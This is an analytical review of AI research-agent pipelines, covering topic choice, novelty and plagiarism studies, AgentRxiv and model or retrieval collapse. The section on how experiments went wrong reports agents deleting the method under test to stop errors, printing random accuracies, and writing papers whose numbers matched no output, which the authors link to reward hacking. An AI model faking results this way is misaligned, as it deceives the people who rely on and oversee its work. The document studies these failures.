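| 12 | gpt-6.1-sol | As in run 11, starting from recent technologies | 17 | Society (15) | Wastewater surveillance |
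| 13 | Opus 5.5 | Unchanged | 15 | Society (15) | Translating weather warnings |

The clearest shift came between runs 10 and 11, which used the same model. For run 11, Fujimura removed the restriction to computer science and added one sentence suggesting that the agent look for societal problems it could study with open data. Of the 15 questions, 14 were about society, compared with none in run 10. But the new instructions also named different readers and told the agent not to take its topics from the limits on the run. He added that instruction because 7 of the 15 questions in run 10 were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates, which resembled the limits the agent was working under.

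He calls these results observations rather than controlled comparisons, which is fair. The model also matters. Between runs 7 and 8 the model changed but the stated area did not, and questions about AI or research practice fell from 15 of 18 to 4 of 15. The wording of one or two sentences seems to have a large influence, but nobody has measured that influence separately.

Runs 9 and 10 are the most relevant to feedback loops. They used the same model and nearly the same instructions for choosing a topic, and neither had access to the other. By Fujimura's matching, seven questions in run 10 still had a close counterpart in run 9. A model draws its questions from the same probabilities each time, so it can keep returning to the same ideas without reading its own papers. Evidence that a feedback loop narrows a model's ideas therefore has to show more repetition than occurred between these two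 runs.

### Five runs with the finished system

The evaluation used five runs with frozen instructions, now in English. The runs produced 77 questions, though similar ones recurred from run to run. All were about society or the environment, and the largest groups were environment (17), disasters and water (14), and food and agriculture (12).

The agent rejected most of them for reasons the checks cover. Sometimes it couldn't get the model or data it needed, and sometimes earlier work was too close. One question, whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, had the second-highest score in its run, but the agent dropped it because it couldn't access the software's weights or outputs.

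Starting from technologies didn't prevent repetition either. AlphaEarth, which turns satellite images into embeddings of places, appeared on the list of technologies in all five runs and in four of the five chosen studies. The last two studies used the same inventory of American wetlands. The procedure requires a recent technology whose public outputs can be compared with public facts, and few technologies meet all these conditions.

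The critic made 119 points across the five runs, and the agent accepted 89 of them at least in part. None of the 119 points changed which question the agent chose. One likely reason is that its instructions forbid it from accepting or rejecting a question based on the critic's ranking. The critic did change how the agent studied the chosen question. In a study of Swiss crops, for instance, the agent had planned to calibrate and test its method on the same machine-classified map, so errors in the map would have affected both the calibration and the test. After the critique, it used farmers' declarations.

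Fujimura departed from his plan in one important way. He had run a pilot, frozen the system and then pre-registered five further runs, fixing the plan in writing before seeing their results. The plan excluded the pilot. After seeing three of the five results, he amended the plan to count the pilot as the first run and skipped the last planned run. He discloses this as a deviation.

The amendment substituted the pilot, whose result was already known, for a run that had not been made. This doesn't seem to have made the papers look better, since the pilot's main result was negative and one of the two outside model reviewers gave it the lowest scores of the series. The substitution matters more for the claim that all five runs finished, because the run he never made might have failed.

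Readers can inspect much of this in the records. The agent commits its plans to version control before the experiments that use them, lists each claim with its evidence, and provides one command that regenerates the numbers, tables and figures. The records aren't perfect, since in three runs the agent mistook an old message for a new one and allowed itself as much as 260 extra seconds.

The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, reran every first draft and got the same numbers. Its most serious finding was about a wetland study that tested whether satellite embeddings help to match similar sites. As a control, the agent had shuffled the embeddings, and the shuffled ones changed the result about as much as the real ones. The agent had written a rule beforehand for qualifying such a claim, but the draft's abstract still reported the improvement. After the review, the paper stated that the study had not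 shown that the embeddings caused an improvement.

Rerunning the code can't reveal a mistake in it, because the rerun repeats the mistake. The system also did not review the final versions again. Two outside models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, read only the finished papers and gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design, although the agent had chosen its questions partly for being unpredictable.

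### Why the best-scoring conjecture disappoints

When a pipeline picks the conjecture with the highest score, that conjecture's true quality is, on average, lower than its score. Suppose a model scores ten conjectures, and each score is the conjecture's true quality plus an error. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have variance 1 + 1 = 2 and standard deviation √2, or about 1.41.

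The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average. The best score is therefore, on average,

1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18

Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any score is quality. The winner's expected score is 2.18, of which 1.09 is quality and 1.09 is error, because a conjecture is more likely to come first when error raises its score.

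Selection still helps here. A random pick has an expected quality of 0, and a perfect scorer's pick from ten conjectures would have 1.54. Doubling the list from five conjectures to ten raises the winner's expected quality from 0.82 to 1.09. Larger scoring errors raise the winner's expected score but lower its expected quality. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the expected best score of ten rises to 3.44 and the winner's expected quality falls to 0.69.

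Averaging in the scores of a second scorer, with independent errors of the same size, would halve the variance of the error and raise the winner's expected quality from 1.09 to 1.26. Doubling the list again instead, to twenty, would raise it to 1.32, but only if the added conjectures weren't near-copies of the first ten. The critic in Fujimura's system could have been the second scorer, but the rule against using its ranking prevents this. Adding up five scores from the same agent would help less, since an agent that overrates a question's novelty may well overrate its impact too.

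All of this assumes the errors are random. If the scorer consistently scores a certain kind of conjecture too high, averaging won't remove the bias, and a second scorer with the same bias won't correct it.

### Whether the ideas are new and good

The best evidence on this comes from two linked studies in natural language processing. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ideas from 49 researchers with ideas from a pipeline built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all on ways of prompting language models. For each topic, the pipeline retrieved up to 120 papers and wrote 4,000 short ideas. Each prompt included ten papers chosen at random from the top of the retrieved list, along with the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid repeating them. Even so, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas remained after the software removed any whose embedding had a cosine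 similarity above 0.8 with an earlier one.

The pipeline ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament. In each of five rounds, it paired ideas with similar scores, and the model gave a point to the one it judged better. Given pairs of real conference submissions, the same model picked the accepted paper 71.4% of the time.

Seventy-nine researchers then reviewed the ideas without knowing where they came from, and rated the pipeline's ideas as more novel than the human ones, 5.64 against 4.84 out of 10. The difference held up in three statistical tests. The people may not have submitted their best ideas, since 37 of the 49 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their own ideas. When Si and colleagues split the reviewers into two groups, the groups agreed 56.1% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter, with 50% expected by chance.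 The best model judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, so a pipeline that relies on such a judge to choose among finished ideas is choosing almost at random.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the human ones to 43 researchers. Each researcher carried out one idea, spending 103 hours on average, and wrote a short paper. New reviewers, who again didn't know whether a person or the model had proposed the idea, scored the papers and code.

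| Average score out of 10 | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on all four measures. The model's ideas ended up lower on each, but with only 43 ideas the final differences are not statistically significant. The results support the conclusion that the model's advantage disappeared, but not that its ideas were worse.

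Luck in selection explains only a little of this drop. The 24 executed ideas had somewhat higher first ratings for effectiveness than the full set of model ideas (6.0 against about 5.5), so some decline was likely. But their ratings fell to 4.1, well below the full set's first ratings. The model's ranking, rather than the reviewers' scores, had also selected most of these ideas. The reviewers therefore seem to have overrated the model's ideas in particular.

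The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before any experiment, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and rated the idea accordingly. Afterwards they could see the results, the missing comparisons and the cost. Reviewers had also praised some of the model's ideas for ambitious plans, such as asking native speakers to judge the output, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. The researchers made this change to six model ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions. Si and colleagues also found that scores before execution were mostly only weakly correlated with scores after it, which is a problem for any pipeline that picks one conjecture from a list before testing anything.

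An idea can also look new because the reader doesn't know where it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to assume plagiarism and look for the source. The experts examined 50 model-written documents: 36 new proposals from a slightly smaller version of the 2024 pipeline, four published examples from that study, and ten papers by The AI Scientist. In 12 of the 50 (24%), they found the method matched an earlier one step by step or borrowed a significant part of it without credit, and the researchers behind the earlier work agreed. Including cases where those researchers could not be reached raises the figure to 36%.

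One of the 12 was a published example called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". It followed an existing paper on measuring a language model's uncertainty but renamed its concepts, for example calling a weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph". The reviewers in the 2024 study had not noticed the similarity.

Experts who expect plagiarism may find too much of it, and in four cases researchers whose work was supposedly copied lowered the similarity score by two points or more. The study also has no human-written proposals for comparison, so it can't show whether people borrow less. Still, the confirmed cases show that a high novelty rating from experts doesn't establish novelty. This also weakens the conclusion of *Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) that some multi-step workflows reduce plagiarism. Six experts gave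 the best of those workflows about 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, but nobody searched for sources that its plans might have copied.

Gupta and Pruthi tested automatic checks on proposals that a model had generated as deliberate copies of known papers, and the checks did poorly. GPT-4o recognised the copying 89% of the time when it was given the source paper, but 68.5% of the time when it had to find the source through Semantic Scholar. Claude 3.5 Sonnet managed 51.3% on the search version. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 proposals they gave it. The main difficulty was finding the source paper.

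Newer work also finds that models overrate novelty. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026) report in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* that model judges consistently rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed, and that the judges often missed how narrow the questions were. In *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), no model tested correctly identified any idea in the lowest novelty category, even with related papers in the prompt.

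Models can also make the opposite error and present a new question as already studied. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, which tended to overstate what related papers had established. When Zyskind assembled a fixed answer from the model's separate judgement and separate checks of each cited paper, the share of answers that plainly called the question unstudied rose to 95%. A pipeline could adopt this fairly easily by asking the model separately whether a conjecture is new, and recording the answer, before it writes anything about related work.

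## AgentRxiv, where agents build on their own papers

Fujimura's runs had no access to each other and repeated questions, whereas agents on AgentRxiv can search everything they have written. Schmidgall and Moor built AgentRxiv in 2025 and ran the same research task with and without access to the agents' earlier papers. This comparison is the clearest experiment so far on feeding papers back into the corpus.

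### The laboratory and the server

The papers come from Agent Laboratory, a pipeline in which language-model agents play the roles of a research group's members. Schmidgall, Su and colleagues designed it to take a research idea from a person and return code and a report (*Agent Laboratory*, 2025). For AgentRxiv, Schmidgall and Moor supplied only a research direction, and the agents came up with the ideas.

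A "PhD student" agent searches for papers, summarises them and agrees on an experiment with a "postdoc" agent. Two "engineer" agents write the code that loads the data. A module called mle-solver then writes the experiment, runs it, repairs errors and keeps the version that a language model scores highest. Another module, paper-solver, drafts and edits the report, and also keeps the version that a language model scores highest. In the autonomous mode that Schmidgall and Moor used, no person intervenes between the literature review and the finished paper.

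AgentRxiv is a small web application that runs on the researcher's own computer and ranks the uploaded papers by cosine similarity to a query. Before writing each new paper, the agents had to review five of the pipeline's own earlier papers from AgentRxiv and five papers from arXiv, the public preprint server.

In the released code of *Agent Laboratory*, an agent first sees a five-sentence summary of each paper, written by OpenAI's gpt-4o mini, and can then ask for the full text. A summary that short could easily leave out a caveat. The server also lists the current date as every paper's publication date, so the dates don't show which of two papers came later. The code can't be an exact record of the experiments, because its single-laboratory mode switches AgentRxiv off.

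### Forty papers on one benchmark

The research direction was to improve accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with known answers, through "reasoning and prompt engineering". The agents used OpenAI's o3-mini to do the research, and they had to improve the accuracy of gpt-4o mini. Both models have long been superseded, so the scores are mainly useful for comparison with each other. The agents could only change the prompts, the number of calls to gpt-4o mini and how its answers were combined; they could not retrain it.

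| Set-up | Best accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| gpt-4o mini with a plain prompt | 70.2% |
| One laboratory without access to earlier agent papers | 73.8% |
| One laboratory with access, 40 papers | 78.2% |
| Three further runs of one laboratory | 77.4% on average |
| Three laboratories sharing a server, 120 papers | 79.8% (78.7% on average per laboratory) |

Accuracy rose from 70.2% to 78.2%, a gain of 8 points, or 40 more correct answers out of 500. The abstract reports this as an 11.4% improvement, which is relative to the starting accuracy. The best accuracy rose to 72.8% with a method called Meta-Mirror Prompting, to 74.6% with Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Verification and eventually to 78.2%. Without access to earlier agent papers, accuracy levelled off at 73.4% to 73.8% after about ten papers.

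Schmidgall and Moor describe accuracy as increasing steadily with each paper, but their chart plots the best result so far, which can only rise or stay level. The results of individual papers were much more uneven, and a large share of the experiments had close to 0% accuracy because of major bugs in the code.

The agents reused earlier work without being told to. Some papers were explicit second versions, such as "Meta-Mirror Prompting 2" and "PCC+", which extended Progressive Confidence Cascade. In others, the agents combined or modified several earlier methods to make a new one.

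Three laboratories working in parallel reached 76.2% after seven papers, while a single laboratory needed 23. The chart appears to count papers per laboratory. If so, the three had written about 21 papers between them, and working in parallel saved time but barely reduced the total number of papers. The parallel run cost $279.60, compared with $92.00 for the single laboratory, and its laboratories sometimes duplicated each other's experiments.

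Schmidgall and Moor report that a paper took 1.36 hours and cost $3.11 on average, but their totals of $92.00 for 40 papers and $279.60 for 120 both come to about $2.30 per paper. Either figure is far less than the cost of having a person check the result.

### Simultaneous Divergence Averaging

The method that reached 78.2% is called Simultaneous Divergence Averaging (SDA). For each problem, it works as follows:

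1. It asks the model for two step-by-step solutions. The "Precise Solver" uses a low temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, and the "Creative Evaluator" uses a high one.
2. It extracts a final answer and a confidence score from each solution.
3. It computes an embedding of each full solution and the cosine similarity between the two.
4. If the similarity reaches a threshold, it takes the answer with the higher confidence. Otherwise, it sends the model another prompt to reconcile the two solutions.

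Suppose the first solution ends in 48 with confidence 0.9, the second ends in 54 with confidence 0.7, and the threshold is 0.85 (all invented figures). If the similarity is 0.92, the method returns 48. If it is 0.60, the model has to reconsider. One weakness is that SDA compares the full texts rather than the answers, so it would treat two solutions as consistent if they were worded almost identically but reached different results, as in the 0.92 case.

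SDA resembles self-consistency, a method from 2023 that samples several solutions and takes the most common answer. Three plagiarism detectors found no copying in the abstracts of the best papers, though such tools can miss a renamed method. Schmidgall and Moor also inspected the papers and concluded that the better discoveries were mostly variations on existing algorithms, but they consider SDA potentially novel.

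They then tested SDA on three other benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (questions from many disciplines) and MedQA (American medical licensing exams). They also tried it on four more models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Benchmark | gpt-4o mini, plain prompt | gpt-4o mini, SDA | Five-model average, plain prompt | Five-model average, SDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
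| MATH-500 | 70.2% | 78.2% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| MedQA | 74.9% | 81.6% | 79.6% | 85.6% |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.1% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.4% | 38.9% | 52.2% | 51.6% |

All five models improved their average score across the four benchmarks, by between 1.6 points (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) and 3.8 points (gpt-4o mini). On GPQA Diamond, the average over the models fell by 0.6 points, while gpt-4o mini gained 2.5 points. Neither change means much, because the benchmark has only 198 questions and a gain of 2.5 points is five more correct answers.

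The MATH-500 row is more surprising. An average gain of 1.0 point over five models is a total of 5 points. If gpt-4o mini gained 8 points, the other four models together lost 3, an average of 0.75 points each, on the benchmark for which the agents developed the method. Alternatively, gpt-4o mini may have gained less when Schmidgall and Moor measured it again. There is some sign of this, because its four plain-prompt scores in the table average 61.2%, while the same average is 64.5% in the comparison across models. Either way, the 8-point gain on MATH-500 did not carry over to the other models.

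SDA also makes two or three calls to the model for each problem, while the plain prompt makes one. Schmidgall and Moor don't compare it with a method that uses the same number of calls, such as taking the most common of three ordinary answers. The gains on MedQA and MMLU-Pro are therefore good evidence that SDA beats a single plain prompt, but not that its steps are better than asking the model the same question more than once.

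### How much the earlier papers helped

A score on 500 questions comes with sampling error. For a true accuracy p and n questions, the standard error near 75% is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) = 0.019, or 1.9 points

A single score could easily be 2 points too high or too low, and occasionally 4.

The agents also used the same questions to pick the best of 40 methods and to report its accuracy. The released code includes sample instructions from some of the experiments to write a plan "aimed at maximizing performance on the test set" and to evaluate on all 500 questions, with none held back for a final check. As with the best-scoring conjecture, part of the winning method's score is probably due to luck.

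Suppose all 40 methods had a true accuracy of 74% and independent sampling errors of 1.96 points, the standard error at that accuracy. The largest of 40 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.16 on average, so the best score would be about

74 + 2.16 × 1.96 = 78.2%

That is exactly SDA's score. The calculation exaggerates the role of luck, because every method answered the same questions, and an easy or hard set would move all the scores together. But it shows that a rising record on one test is, on its own, weak evidence of progress.

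The laboratory without access also kept its best result on the same 500 questions, so it had a similar chance of getting a lucky score, yet it didn't get past 73.8%. Its early plateau is roughly what we would expect if later attempts didn't build on earlier ones. If scores varied from paper to paper with a standard deviation of 2 points, going from ten papers to 40 would raise the best score by only about 1.2 points on average. The laboratory with access kept improving for longer, which suggests that its later attempts were better on average, not just more numerous.

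The three further runs averaged 77.4%, so the original 78.2% was not just one lucky run, assuming they used the same set-up. But Schmidgall and Moor don't describe any repeats without access, or give the spread of the repeats with it. The four runs with access average 77.6%, which is 3.8 points above the run without. If the standard deviation between runs were 1 point, the standard error of that gap would be √(1/4 + 1), or about 1.1 points, and the gap would be convincing. If the standard deviation were 2 points, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and the gap could plausibly be chance.

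Even if the gap is real, it doesn't establish that reading papers was what helped. Agents with access reviewed ten papers instead of five, and half of the ten reported how particular prompts had scored on exactly the questions the agents would face next. A plain list of methods and scores might have worked as well, or better, since it wouldn't have required writing 40 papers. Readers also can't trace the winning method back to particular agent papers. Schmidgall and Moor list five works from the literature review behind SDA, on subjects such as self-consistency and structured prompting, and all five are by human researchers.

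The transfer tests don't settle this either. Nobody selected SDA for its score on MedQA or MMLU-Pro, so luck in selection can't explain its gains there. Those gains support the method, but a laboratory without access might have found one that transfers equally well. Schmidgall and Moor didn't report transfer results for the best method from the run without access.

The parallel laboratories have an even smaller advantage. Their best score of 79.8% beats the single laboratory's by 1.6 points, or eight questions, but it is the best of 120 papers rather than 40. Under the same assumption of independent errors, the extra papers alone would raise the best score by about 0.8 points.

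### How the experiments and papers went wrong

Schmidgall and Moor say invented results were probably the most common problem they faced. They describe several ways a paper could end up reporting something that never happened.

When code failed with an error, a language model rewrote it to remove the error, sometimes by deleting the method under test or replacing it with a placeholder. In those cases, the program ran without crashing but no longer tested the idea in the paper.

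In other cases, the code printed realistic results without running an experiment. It might set the accuracy using random values, chosen so that the method appeared to beat all earlier ones. A person who read only the output log would see nothing wrong.

When the code failed and the module ran out of attempts, the agents generally reported, as they should have, that they had not tested the method properly. But some papers gave plausible numbers that matched neither the code nor its output.

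The agents also sometimes planned experiments that were impossible to run. Some depended on a temperature setting for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which don't accept one. When the setting caused an error, the agents removed it, and the paper described the experiment as though the setting had worked. The pipeline couldn't go back and revise the plan at that point. Without the setting, a method like SDA, which needs one low and one high temperature, would lose its central feature.

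Schmidgall and Moor suspect that reward hacking at the writing stage was part of the cause. If the model reviewer that chooses among the drafts rates papers higher when they report higher accuracy, it is more likely to choose drafts with inflated numbers.

The scoring function in the released code makes this quite plausible. It gives the reviewer the research plan and the text of the paper, but not the code or its output, so the reviewer can't compare the reported numbers with the real ones. The reviewer gives nine ratings, and the program converts each into a fraction of its maximum and combines them with these weights:

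| Rating | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overall | 1.0 |
| Contribution | 0.4 |
| Presentation | 0.2 |
| Soundness, quality, clarity, originality, significance, reviewer's confidence | 0.1 each |

The program divides the weighted sum by the total weight, 2.2, and multiplies by 10. One more point out of 10 on the overall rating therefore raises the final score by 0.1 / 2.2 × 10, or 0.45. A drop in soundness from 4 to 1, the lowest rating, lowers it by only 0.1 × 0.75 / 2.2 × 10, or 0.34. A draft can thus gain more from one extra point on the overall rating than it loses from the lowest soundness rating. The confidence term is also odd, because a reviewer who is more confident in a harsh verdict gives the paper a slightly higher score.

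Still, the selection was weak, because the published settings allow only one round of editing after the first draft, which left few drafts to choose from. The scores also did not change o3-mini's weights, so the model couldn't learn to exaggerate from them. Nobody ran the pipeline without the score to see whether fabrications became rarer.

The prompts may have contributed too. In the released code, the instructions for writing experiments include the requirement that the method "MUST not get 0% accuracy". This is a reasonable way to get a model to look for a bug, but a model that can't find the bug can also meet the requirement by printing a better number. The instructions for interpreting the results call for "an exciting interpretation that could make a compelling paper". The AI Scientist had a similar problem when its prompt required ablations that the system had not run.

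Schmidgall and Moor dealt with invented results by having people check each program's code and output before reporting an accuracy. This makes the published scores much more credible than the papers themselves, but the experiment depended on human work that the cost of $3.11 per paper doesn't include.

### Whether faulty papers stayed on the server

People checked the accuracies that Schmidgall and Moor reported in their article, but the agents read the papers on the server. The article doesn't mention anyone removing or correcting a faulty paper there. It is also inconsistent about which papers reached the server. In one passage, laboratories upload a paper when it improves performance, while in others every new paper is available immediately.

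The released code copies each paper into the server's upload folder as soon as the writing stage ends, whatever its score. Three model reviewers read the paper only afterwards, and by default the program finishes the project regardless of what they write. The server has no way to withdraw a paper or mark it as wrong, and its search ranks papers by similarity alone.

The timing also suggests that people did not check each paper before the next run could find it. The single laboratory wrote 40 papers in a total of 50.6 hours, an average of one every 76 minutes. Later runs could therefore probably retrieve faulty papers, but nobody has reported how many there were or whether a later paper relied on one.

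If they did stay, the record rose anyway. One likely reason is that the task partly corrects such errors. An agent that reads an invented score of 85% and builds on the method still has to run its own version on the 500 questions. If the method doesn't work and the new code is sound, the false claim wastes one run. For a theory paper of the kind Liz Lemma writes, the next run would have no such test, so a false claim could pass from paper to paper.

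Schmidgall and Moor recommend a verification module that combines automatic checks with selective human oversight. They also acknowledge that raising accuracy on one benchmark is a narrow part of scientific discovery.

### Later systems that keep their findings

Several later systems store papers or findings for future runs. *PARNESS* (2026) argues that if every run starts from zero, running a system many times in a row is no more informative than running it the same number of times in parallel. The AgentRxiv run without access to earlier papers is consistent with this, since its results levelled off after about ten papers. A year of stored work won't fit into a prompt, so PARNESS keeps its records in several databases outside the model and retrieves a small selection for each step.

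*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, one of two systems in which agents review papers or findings. A reviewer agent assesses each submission using instructions modelled on NeurIPS workshop guidelines. Accepted papers go into an "Archive Room", where other agents can read, cite and build on them. The archive's list shows when each paper appeared, which AgentRxiv's search results did not. Station is the most direct successor to AgentRxiv, and it reviews papers before storing them. How much this review helps depends on whether the reviewer is stricter than The AI Scientist's, which was lenient.

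In ASCollab, from *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), a population of agents review each other's findings and share an archive. The agents use the archive in both their research and their reviews. This can help a reviewer recognise a repeated idea, but a mistake in the archive can also make a later paper with the same mistake look well supported.

Other designs store failures, while AgentRxiv recorded them only when a paper happened to mention them. *ARIS* (2026) keeps a wiki of papers, ideas, experiments and claims, including rejected ideas, so that a later session can recognise directions already explored. Links between entries record relationships, such as whether one supports, contradicts, invalidates or supersedes another. Such links could keep a failed replication attached to the claim it refutes, whereas on AgentRxiv it would just be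 another paper with a similar embedding.

In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), agents running numerical experiments share a bank of failures. Each agent logs its questions, experiments, findings and decisions, such as narrowing a claim or abandoning a route, and it can add to the log but not rewrite it. The agents also record why they used an entry from the bank, so a reader can see how an old failure influenced a new proposal. But the findings include the agent's assessment of its own work, and a mistaken assessment could discourage later agents from pursuing a good idea. An idea wrongly recorded as a failure may be harder to correct than one wrongly recorded as a success, because fewer agents will try it again.

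Some systems also keep the evidence with the finding. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing the ordinary paper with a package that an agent can search and run. The package contains the code, the evidence for the claims and a tree of the research process, which records the hypothesis behind each dead end, how it failed and the lesson. In *Epi* (2026), the agent stores reusable lessons and dead ends with references to the code and experimental outputs behind them. A fixed verifier evaluates the work, so the agent shouldn't be able to improve its score by changing the measure of success, though it could still find a weakness in the verifier.

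*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026) adds rules for changing direction. Each research plan cites the findings that motivated it and lists in advance the controls and the results that would lead the agents to reject the hypothesis. The agent carrying out a plan can refine the method but needs a new plan to change the hypothesis. The system stores each finding with its source experiments, its scope and the status of its assessment. On AgentRxiv, a paper could describe a temperature setting that the code no longer used, and a later agent would have had to find and read the original code to notice. A link to the source experiment makes that check much easier, though a person or an agent still has to do it.

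## What happens when a model retrieves its own writing

On AgentRxiv, agents that could read the pipeline's earlier papers scored higher than agents that could not. But retrieving its own writing can also harm a model's work. The model can keep returning to one answer where it used to give several, and a false claim in the corpus can become a premise of the next paper. Several teams have measured the loss of variety in simulations, while the case for inherited errors is based mostly on argument and arithmetic.

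### Model collapse and the reply to it

Researchers first studied this problem in training. Shumailov and colleagues found that when models train repeatedly on model-written text, their output becomes less varied and eventually stops resembling the original data. Druck and Smith explain why with a die. Suppose we roll a fair die ten times and then reweight it so that each face comes up as often as it did in those ten rolls. If none of the rolls was a 2, the new die can never land on 2. Ten rolls of a fair die have a 73% chance of missing at least one face. A lost face never returns, so if we keep rolling and reweighting, we eventually get a die that always shows the same number.

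Rare items are the most likely to be lost. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process as early collapse, in which the model loses rare cases, followed by late collapse, in which its output varies little and differs greatly from the original data.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replied that this happens when each generation's text replaces the previous data. In the die example, if we keep the original ten rolls and add new ones, no face that appeared in the original rolls can disappear. The original rolls still become a smaller share of the data if every batch is the same size, falling from a half to a third to a quarter and so on. But according to *Position* (2025), a review of the dispute, the model's error stays within limits if the old data is kept, whereas it grows without limit if new data replaces old.

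*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that mixing in real data does not remove the damage unless the model-written share shrinks to almost nothing. The two sides partly measure different things. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of real data, and a mixture can be worse than real data without getting worse with each generation.

A pipeline that stores its papers normally adds them to the corpus without deleting anything. However, if all ten passages in the model's prompt are its own writing, the number of older papers still in the corpus makes no difference to that answer.

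### RAG collapse

Druck and Smith tested this in August 2026 with 1,019 questions. Most were entity questions, such as "What are the best restaurants in San Francisco?", whose answers compare named things. The rest, which they call editorial questions, were mostly requests for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. For each question, they collected the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026.

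In each round, the model answered the question ten times from the documents in its prompt. It then expanded one or more of these answers into online articles, under an instruction not to change the answer. Druck and Smith fed the articles back in three different designs:

- **Replace All** swaps every document in the prompt for a self-authored article after each round, for ten rounds.
- **Replace One** swaps one original document for one article per round, so that no originals are left by round 10, and runs for 20 rounds.
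- **Search** adds one article per round to a pool that also keeps the originals, and retrieves the ten passages closest to the question. It runs for 30 rounds.

The Search design most closely resembles a research pipeline with a feedback loop, because old and new documents are candidates for the same limited space in the prompt.

An entity question counts as collapsed when all ten answers in a round name exactly the same things. An editorial question counts as collapsed when GPT-5.2 judged every pair of answers it checked to be paraphrases. This second test is looser because GPT-5.2 checked only ten of the 45 possible pairs. If two of the 45 pairs differed, a random sample of ten would miss both 60% of the time.

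| Design and model | Entity questions collapsed, first round | Entity questions collapsed, last round | Editorial questions collapsed, first round | Editorial questions collapsed, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3.0% | 88.1% | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3.3% | 80.0% | 6.7% | 68.9% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7% | 91.7% | 11.1% | 97.8% |
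| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2.0% | 77.2% | 31.6% | 75.4% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 73.9% | 7.8% | 83.3% |

Of the 1,528 simulations, 1,216 (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% already met the definition of collapse in the first round, before the model saw any of its own articles. Druck and Smith also ran a control without self-authored articles and saw only the ordinary variation between answers. They give no figures for the control, but a rise from 3% to 88% is hard to explain by chance.

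In the Search design alone, about 75% of the simulations ended in collapse even though the original documents stayed in the pool. Keeping the original data therefore protects against collapse much less in retrieval than it seems to in training.

The collapse also started quickly. After a single replacement, 23 of the 101 entity questions (22.8%) had collapsed, compared with 29 (28.7%) when articles replaced every document. Druck and Smith take this as a sign that one self-authored article has a disproportionate influence, but the comparison probably exaggerates that influence somewhat. A single article gives the model one complete answer to copy, whereas after a full replacement the prompt still holds much of the original variety, because its articles are based on different answers from the first round.

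Chance largely determines which answer survives. When Druck and Smith asked for the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* was in all ten answers in the first round and in none in the tenth. They ran a question about streamers on the video site Twitch nine times, and different names survived each time. A model that converges hasn't necessarily found the best answer. A research pipeline could likewise settle on one line of work because of which papers it happened to write first.

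Questions were less likely to collapse when the first answers named a wider variety of things, though the correlation was modest (−0.34). Longer passages made collapse faster and more likely, perhaps because a long passage can hold a complete answer. The effect of passage length would be fairly easy to test in a research pipeline, since the designer chooses how to split the papers into passages.

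### Why models favour their own articles

Druck and Smith looked at what the model cited in the second round of Replace One, when its sources were one article it had written and the remaining originals. The citation rate was 38.9% for the model's own articles, 9.4% for originals that a detector classed as AI-generated, and 7.4% for human-written originals. AI authorship alone therefore made little difference.

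To test whether the self-authored articles were cited more because they were better, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 rate every document from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. The self-authored articles scored higher on most of them, especially on how directly they answered the question. Among documents with full marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the citation rate was 38.2% for the 75 self-authored documents and 13.3% for the 118 originals. In a regression that controlled for all eight ratings, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate (95% interval 23 to 29), while being an AI-generated original added nothing.

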